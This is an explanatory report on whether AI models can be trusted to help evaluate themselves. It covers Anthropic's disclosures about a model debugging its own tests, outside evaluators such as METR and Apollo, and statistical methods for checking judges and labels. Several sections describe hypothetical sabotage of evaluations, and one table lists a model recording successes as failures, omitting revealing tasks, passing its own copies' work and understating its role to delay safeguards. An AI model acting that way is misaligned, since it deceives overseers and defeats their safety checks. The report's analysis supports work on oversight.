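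Anthropic acknowledged that a model with goals its developer didn't intend could influence the software that measures its capabilities, for instance by making a test of dangerous skills record successes as failures. It didn't think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It doubted that its usual training would give a model dangerous, coherent goals, and it had found no evidence of them. It also warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand, and said it was monitoring the risk and developing ways to reduce it.

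### Is the reassurance circular?

Critics soon objected that a clean result is weak reassurance if the model helped to run the evaluation. Suppose there is a 1% chance before testing that a model has dangerous goals, and that tests would reveal them 80% of the time if the model didn't interfere. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 0.2%. If the model could interfere with half of the tests that would have caught it, a clean result lowers the chance only to 0.6%. If it could interfere with all of them, the chance stays at 1%.

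The objection is therefore correct about the clean result. But the risk in this example was low before the tests, so it remains low even with complete interference. Anthropic's conclusion could likewise hold if Anthropic is right about its training methods. However, its confidence in those methods presumably comes from experience with earlier models, and Anthropic says that its evaluation process increasingly relies on its models.

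Some of the evidence about Opus 4.6 also came from tests by outside organisations: the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs. A separate team within Anthropic criticised the internal findings on dangerous capabilities. In its disclosure, Anthropic doesn't identify which evaluations the model debugged, so a reader can't tell how much of the evidence the objection affects.

A bigger gap is that both of Anthropic's reasons concern deliberate interference, but a model or a person can also break a test without bad intentions. After releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved its method for detecting cheating and found three more cases on a test called Humanity's Last Exam, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. On BrowseComp, a test of finding facts online, it found 11 more unintended solutions in the multi-agent version. After it removed the leaked answers and reran those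 problems, the agents still solved eight of them, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. These errors were tiny, and Anthropic doesn't blame them on the model's debugging, but they show that scores can be wrong without anyone intending it.

### What could go wrong in each job

The effect of a fault depends on what the model was doing. These are examples of what could happen:

| The model's job | Ordinary error | Shared blind spot | Deliberate distortion |
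|---|---|---|---|
| Writing test code | A time limit is too short, so good programs fail | Neither the program nor its test allows for leap years | The code records some successes as failures |
| Generating test cases | The answer key contains mistakes | No question covers a subject the model has misunderstood | The model leaves out tasks that would reveal a dangerous skill |
| Grading | The same answer gets different marks on different days | The grader accepts a mistake it would have made itself | The grader passes bad work by copies of itself |
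| Summarising results | The summary gives a wrong number | The model dismisses a real warning as noise | The summary omits the worst case |
| Rating the developer's progress | The model puts a task in the wrong category | The model overlooks human work that nobody wrote down | The model understates its role to delay stricter safeguards |

Engineers can find many ordinary errors in test code by running it on answers they already know to be right or wrong. They are less likely to check for errors when the score seems plausible. A team that expects 60% and gets 40% will search for a bug, but a team that gets 60% because two bugs cancel out probably won't. On a test of dangerous skills, bugs that lower the score are the harmful ones because they make the model look safer than it is.

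A blind spot shared by a model and its grader is harder to find, as with the medical models that accepted most of their own wrong answers. Even a different grader may have the same blind spot. The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs* describes a study of more than 130 models in which Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar errors. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models with errors similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for differences in performance. A developer that replaces the grader with another of its own models may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

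If a model deliberately distorts test code, an engineer can still read the code and run it again. An omission from a summary is harder to spot because a reader has to go back to the raw results to find it, and there may be too many for anyone to read. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and sends about 50 of the highest-priority ones to people. If the system gives an important transcript a low priority, those people won't see it.

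### Claude's rating of Claude's work

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large pieces of work under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured was at AL5.

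Anthropic used Claude models to rate how automated its own work was, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and organised them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude judge assigned the automation level.

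Separating the investigator from the judge should reduce careless ratings, but it helps less with missing information if the judge relies on what the investigator found. Written records may also bias the evaluation in Claude's favour, because an agent's work is logged in detail, while a good idea that a researcher has over lunch may never be written down.

Neither news report mentions a comparison with human ratings. If Anthropic made one, the rate of agreement would help a lot in interpreting the 26%. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters most, because about 64% of the work was at AL3. If the judge wrongly moved one in ten AL3 tasks up to AL4 and made no other mistakes, Claude's true share would be about 19%. If it instead wrongly moved one in ten AL4 tasks down, the true share would be about 29%. As long as the ratings for both months used the same standard, an error of this size would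 leave most of the rise since February intact.

In a study of its programming agent, Claude Code, Anthropic had a model read transcripts and classify each session by its purpose, then compared the labels with automatic logs. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This is a proper outside check on the label, although the figure doesn't show how many coding sessions the model missed. The same method wouldn't work for the research index, because a log can show that code changed but not whether Claude or a person led the work. To check that, people who know the projects would have to rate a sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

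### Scores that outsiders produce

The easiest results to confirm are those that somebody else can measure directly. The ARC Prize Foundation reported that Opus 4.6 scored 69.17% on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that the foundation keeps private. Vals AI, an outside company, measured a score of 60.7% on a test of financial research. A bug in Anthropic's own test software wouldn't have affected either score.

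But these tests don't settle whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, which was the most important question for the release. A model with that ability would need stricter safeguards. Opus 4.6's scores had roughly reached the level at which Anthropic's automated tests could no longer easily rule out that ability, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions of the model's work on long, complex tasks and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones.

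The survey avoids the problem of a model judging itself, but it is weak evidence. Even if the 16 employees were a random sample, their unanimity would be compatible with about one in six employees disagreeing, and all 16 could be wrong. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that a similar survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion, and noted that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic hadn't made public, including its internal tests of AI research ability.

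*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that information about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

### An outside estimate from inside data

METR later examined Anthropic much more closely. It spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, analysing the company's internal data and interviewing employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

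In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz gives METR's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. He compares METR's estimate with the speedups reported in two recent Anthropic system cards, at least 1.5 times in the card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in one for a Haiku model. METR's range is compatible with both figures but too wide to show which is more accurate. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so they were probably not just confirming what they already believed.

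METR's estimate measures the speed of progress, not Claude's share of the work, so it isn't a check on the 26% figure. If Claude instantly finished the 26% of the work it leads and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but that could include AI's help with tasks that people lead.

The estimate is also less independent than the ARC Prize score. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and estimates of how models were progressing. If Anthropic's software had measured those models wrongly, METR could have repeated the error.

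Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, although they could freely share their main conclusions about risk. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that the details could help other developers to speed up. There is some reason to trust METR, because its earlier criticism shows that it will publish a conclusion its host may not like.

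### Evaluators inside the company

Testing only the finished model misses problems that arise earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face as an example. Apollo argues that outsiders need access similar to an employee's. With that access, they could also examine a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

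Anthropic promised such access in September. By 15 October it had started giving this access to a team from METR, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This arrangement is separate from the November assessment, which METR and Anthropic had begun planning earlier in the year. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risk, and METR can publicly question a redaction.

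Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but the companies it works with give it free use of their models.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. METR's work is the most directly relevant to the reliability of OpenAI's own tests. It will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, looking for misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR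 can set its own priorities, within limits agreed with OpenAI.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by developers. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI testing claims such as that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. It may use what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

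## What can break the loop, and at what cost?

Even an evaluator working inside an AI company needs some way to find out whether the model's answers are right. Wang's two-worlds argument shows that an evaluator can't measure a model's calibration from its outputs alone without assuming something about how the model goes wrong. The missing information must come from another source, such as an answer key, a second model, a running program or a proof checker. These sources differ considerably in the information they add and the resources they require.

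### How many labels are enough?

Measuring accuracy takes surprisingly few labels. Suppose a model is right about 90% of the time and an evaluator labels n of its answers, chosen at random. The measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/n), and it falls within 1.96 standard errors of the truth about 95% of the time. For a margin of five percentage points, the evaluator needs:

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

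Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, and a margin of one point takes about 3,500.

Measuring calibration takes more labels because it depends on the model's accuracy at every level of confidence. Evaluators usually group the answers by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the sizes of the gaps, so chance errors don't cancel. If a perfectly calibrated model is always about 90% confident, and an evaluator sorts 200 labelled answers into ten groups of 20, the model will appear to be about five percentage points off. Larger groups reduce the noise, but they can hide real faults because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group offset each other.

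Wang works out the best compromise. Let m be the number of labels and ε the model's error rate, and let L limit how fast the gap can change as confidence changes. (If L is 1, the gap changes by at most one point for each point of confidence.) With randomly chosen questions, the smallest error an evaluator can guarantee in estimating the average gap is then roughly proportional to:

(Lε/m)^(1/3)

The theory leaves the constant open, so the formula gives only a rough idea of size. If we take the constant as 1, with L = 1 and an error rate of 10%, an error of five points takes 800 labels and an error of one point takes 100,000. Even with all 14,042 questions in MMLU, Wang's figures for one model (ε = 0.16 and L = 1.4) give an error of about 2.5 points for calibration, compared with 0.6 for accuracy. (Wang prints 2.8, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

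The problem is worse when errors are rare. The formula's error falls as ε falls, but the gaps that matter shrink faster. Measuring the gap to within the error rate takes about L/ε² labels. With L = 1, that is 100 labels for a model that is wrong 10% of the time and a million for one that is wrong 0.1% of the time. Just detecting a gap as large as the error rate takes about 1/ε labels, because an evaluator with fewer may see no mistakes. A model that is wrong once in 1,000 answers has a 61% chance of answering 500 labelled questions without a mistake, and a model that is wrong twice as often has a 37% chance.

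Evaluators can do much better by choosing which answers to label. In Wang's method, they first use some labels to find out at which confidence levels the model is overconfident or underconfident. They can then keep the sign of each gap, so chance errors start to cancel. The error shrinks in proportion to √(ε/m) and no longer depends on L. With ε = 0.16, L = 2.5 and 10,000 labels, the two formulas give an error of 3.4 points for random questions and 0.4 for chosen ones, which is a larger gain than the fivefold one Wang claims. In a test on MMLU with 2,000 labels, the error with chosen questions was between 0.8 and 0.9 points for all three models. The method needs a large pool of questions for which the model has stated its confidence, but only the chosen ones need labels.

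A label can be very cheap, like the answer to an old exam question, or very expensive. *EuroExec* (2026), which compared language models with experts on business decisions, argues that human evaluation is the best method for open-ended tasks but acknowledges that it is hard to repeat. Another group of experts would give different scores, and the people who judged this year's models may not be available to judge next year's.

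### Answer sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, uses labels to decide how many answers a model should offer if a user wants the set to contain the right one, say, 90% of the time.

1. Take 99 labelled multiple-choice questions and record the probability that the model gave to the right answer on each.
2. Rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and find the 90th. Suppose it is 12%.
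3. On a new question, keep every option to which the model gives at least 12%.

If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the probability assigned to its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90 places, in which case the set contains the right answer.

This argument holds even if the model is poorly calibrated or inaccurate. If the model is nearly guessing, the threshold will be low and the sets will contain most of the options, so the user can at least see that the model's answers aren't much help.

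The guarantee holds only on average across questions. If 80% of questions are easy and their sets always contain the right answer, the sets for the other 20% could contain it only half the time and the overall rate would still be 90%. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to questions where the set has shrunk to a single answer, which are the ones users most want to rely on. It fails when new questions don't resemble the labelled ones. A threshold fitted to exam questions may not work for patients, and an agent whose actions influence what it observes can end up in situations unlike those in the labelled sample. The method is also harder to apply to open-ended questions, because they have no short list of options to keep or discard.

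### Correcting a lenient judge

Labels can also correct the grades given by a judge model. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. The judge grades a large number of answers, and people label a small random sample of them to measure the judge's average error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the version for pass-or-fail grades, where the evaluator subtracts that average error from the judge's overall pass rate.

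For example, suppose a judge passes 90% of a model's 10,000 answers. On another 200 answers that people have labelled, it passes 88%, but only 76% are right. The judge is too lenient by 12 points, so the model's estimated accuracy is 90 − 12 = 78%.

To find the margin of error, count the judge's error as 1 when it passes a wrong answer, −1 when it fails a right one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, which is about what they would have if the judge wrongly passed 29 of the 200 answers and wrongly failed five. The margin is:

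1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000 + 0.4²/200) ≈ 0.056, or 5.6 points

The 200 labels alone would have given an estimate of 76% with a margin of 5.9 points. Adding the 10,000 grades therefore helped only about as much as 25 more labels would have. Grading a million answers would hardly help more, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the labelled sample.

A better judge saves far more labels. If it disagreed with the labels on only 4% of answers, the margin would be about 2.9 points, which would take more than 800 labels without the judge. But if the judge were just as lenient and disagreed on a quarter of the answers, the margin would be nearly seven points, and the evaluator would do better to ignore it.

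The estimate will be right on average even if the judge is badly biased. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which extends the method to search results, points out that having the judge grade more examples reduces the variance without adding bias. The labelled answers do have to be a random sample of the kind of answers the judge is grading, so a correction measured on last year's model may be wrong for this year's.

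*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead uses the judge's pass rates for right and wrong answers, as in the earlier calculation with a fallible judge. In the example, the judge passed 147 of 152 right answers (97%) and 29 of 48 wrong ones (60%). The simplest correction using these rates gives an accuracy of nearly 82%, but with a margin of about ten points, because dividing by the difference between the rates magnifies any error in them. According to the paper, most evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply informal fixes, such as asking it several times, rather than modeling its errors.

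Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. This limit applies to a model that grades its own work. Halving the number is still worthwhile when labels are expensive.

### Asking other models

A second model adds more than a same-model check such as MirageCheck only if it misses different errors from the first. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss an error only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss it 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4% of the time. Of every 100 errors that get past the first judge, the second catches 90 if the misses are independent, but only 36 if they are correlated at 0.6.

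Models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. But more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for which company had made them.

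A judge that grades by its own answers passes wrong answers that match its own and fails right answers that differ. The judges in that study therefore overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge's grades for each model against the true answers to measure the error.

In one example from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. It did so even though Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues also found that when a small model labelled the training data for a larger one, the larger model improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes.

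The problem seems to persist in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two replies was better. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Wrong labels could explain part of that figure, because good judges will all be marked wrong wherever the answer key is mistaken. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently made mistakes on 4% of the questions, their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Wrong labels would also produce only a weak correlation between strong judges and much less accurate ones, and Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.07 between them. They also found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation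 among ten weaker judges, but wrong labels matter much less when judges already make many mistakes of their own.

Statisticians can convert the average correlation ρ among n judges into a number of effective votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). This is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would be equally precise. Besides Kohli and Hossain's group, *SynthAVE* (2026) calculated it for a panel that checked labels for online shopping:

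| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine judges from seven model families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Adding judges soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6 votes. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. (Kohli's questions were about whether one sentence follows from another, and many were chosen because people disagree about them, so other tasks may be kinder to a panel.)

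An evaluator can't tell from the number of effective votes whether to use a panel, though. The *SynthAVE* panel did better than any of its members. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the majority often outvoted it, and an evaluator without labels wouldn't have known which model to believe.

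The figure is even higher for forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. This is weaker evidence of a shared fault than it looks, because errors can also match when nobody could have known the outcome. Two excellent forecasters who both give a 70% chance of rain will have identical errors whether or not it rains.

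*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2026) describes what happens when critics share a blind spot. Suppose 10% of a model's claims are wrong, a fifth of those errors are invisible to every critic of a certain kind, and each critic independently catches half of the rest. If every error they catch gets fixed, one critic cuts the error rate to 6%, three cut it to 3%, and ten cut it to just over 2%, but adding more can never get it below 2%. More critics also raise more false alarms. If each independently flags 5% of good claims by mistake, ten will together flag 40% of them. Getting the error rate below 2% takes something the critics lack, such as new evidence, human expertise or a formal check.

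### Running the program, checking the proof

Running a program, as Absolute Zero does, can show that a model was wrong about it. Reddy M and Karmakar argue that a source of training rewards should be accurate, require few resources and be hard to exploit, and that only formal domains such as programming, mathematics and games now have such a source.

They tested this by training a model to write programs. When a learned judge with fixed weights supplied the reward, the judge's scores kept rising while the programs' real performance fell by 90%. In another run, they ran a tenth of the programs and used the results to keep retraining the judge. Real performance was six times as high as with the fixed judge, and higher than when another language model supplied the new labels. These experiments were small, but they suggest that a training loop may need only a modest but steady supply of real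 outcomes. In a related test, running the programs that the judge rated highest was about ten times as efficient as running random ones, presumably because the judge's mistakes do the most harm there.

Running a program shows what it does on the inputs tested. If it passes 300 randomly chosen tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 1% of inputs of that kind. It may still fail on inputs that the tests leave out, such as leap days, especially if the same model wrote the program and the tests.

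A proof checker can cover every possible input, but only for the property that somebody wrote down. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts a list and writes the requirement as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof checker will correctly accept a proof that it does. The requirement should also have said that the output contains the same items as the input. The checker can't detect the omission because it has no access to what the user wanted.

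Translating an ordinary question into a formal one can therefore reintroduce a model's misunderstanding. For many questions, nobody knows how to do the translation. Reddy M and Karmakar give the example of the claim that a drug target is promising. They also warn that requiring checkable formats may exclude good ideas that are hard to express that way.

Measurement can answer questions that proofs can't, such as how much a box weighs. But a robot that chooses which boxes to weigh may never pick the ones whose weight it would estimate wrongly.

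### A model inside a tool

Some of the tools that agents use are themselves language models. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes an agent that has to assess a task and calls a tool named "risk expert". The tool passes the question to another language model, which replies that the risk is high. The agent's software files this opinion as an observation, alongside readings from databases and sensors, even though nothing was measured. The agent then bases its decision on it.

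They call this semantic laundering and propose to prevent it by sorting tools into three classes. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report on the world. Computations, such as sorting a table, transform existing observations by fixed rules. Generators, such as language models, produce new claims, which the software should never record as observations.

The paper's main theorem is that circular justification is inevitable if software treats every tool's output as an observation and lets those outputs decide which claims to accept. The theorem doesn't apply to software that keeps the three classes apart. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often the problem leads to bad decisions.

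Romanchuk and Bondar seem right that a model's opinion is no stronger as evidence when it arrives through a tool than when it appears in a chat window. But a better second model can help, contrary to what they suggest. An opinion is evidence for a claim if the model is more likely to give it when the claim is true than when it is false, and a model with different training can meet that condition. The agent should treat the opinion as testimony from a fallible source that may share some of the agent's own errors. The classes also overlap in practice, because a database query may return text that a language model wrote.

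### Separate evidence for the examiner

Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) say in *Pseudointelligence* that a model has a capability only relative to a class of evaluators. They borrow the idea from cryptography, where a sequence counts as pseudorandom if a given class of observers can't distinguish it from a truly random one. An evaluator questions either the model or a source of correct answers, then accepts or rejects whichever it questioned. The model passes if the evaluator accepts both with nearly the same probability.

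Murty and colleagues require the model and the evaluator to learn from independent samples of correct answers. If the model's sample contains a misprinted date, an evaluator derived from the model will accept it, but an evaluator trained on a separate sample can reject it, because that sample probably won't contain the same misprint. A developer could therefore use the same architecture for the evaluator if it were trained from scratch on fresh data. Asking the finished model to grade itself doesn't qualify, although the researchers accept that it can be useful for other purposes.

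Independent samples remove accidents of sampling but not errors in the source. If a third of all history websites give the wrong date for an event, both samples will contain that date many times. Murty and colleagues don't calculate how many samples the evaluator needs, though they argue that the resources for evaluation should grow along with those for the model. Their requirement would be hard to meet for a large language model, because developers would have to reserve a great deal of good training data for the evaluator.

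### Comparing the options

| Method | What comes from outside | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on random answers | Correct answers | Future questions resemble the labelled ones | About 138 labels to place an accuracy near 90% within five points, and many more for calibration |
| Labels on chosen answers | Correct answers at selected confidence levels | The calibration gap changes gradually with confidence | Fewer labels, but a large pool of unlabelled questions |
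| Conformal prediction | Correct answers to a sample of questions | New questions come from the same source | Large answer sets when the model is weak |
| Prediction-powered inference | A small labelled sample | It is a random sample of the kind of answers being judged | Labels and judging, with little saving if the judge is weak |
| Other models as judges | Knowledge the first model lacks | The models make different mistakes | Cheap to run, but measuring shared mistakes takes labels |
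| Running programs | What the program actually does | The tests cover the cases that matter | Computing time and careful test design |
| Physical measurement | Readings from the world | The instrument works and the agent hasn't avoided hard cases | Equipment, time and sometimes risk |
| Proof checking | A mechanical check of every step | The formal statement says what people meant | Translation into formal language, which is possible for few subjects |
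| Independently trained evaluator | A separate sample of correct answers | The source itself is sound | Fresh data and a second round of training |
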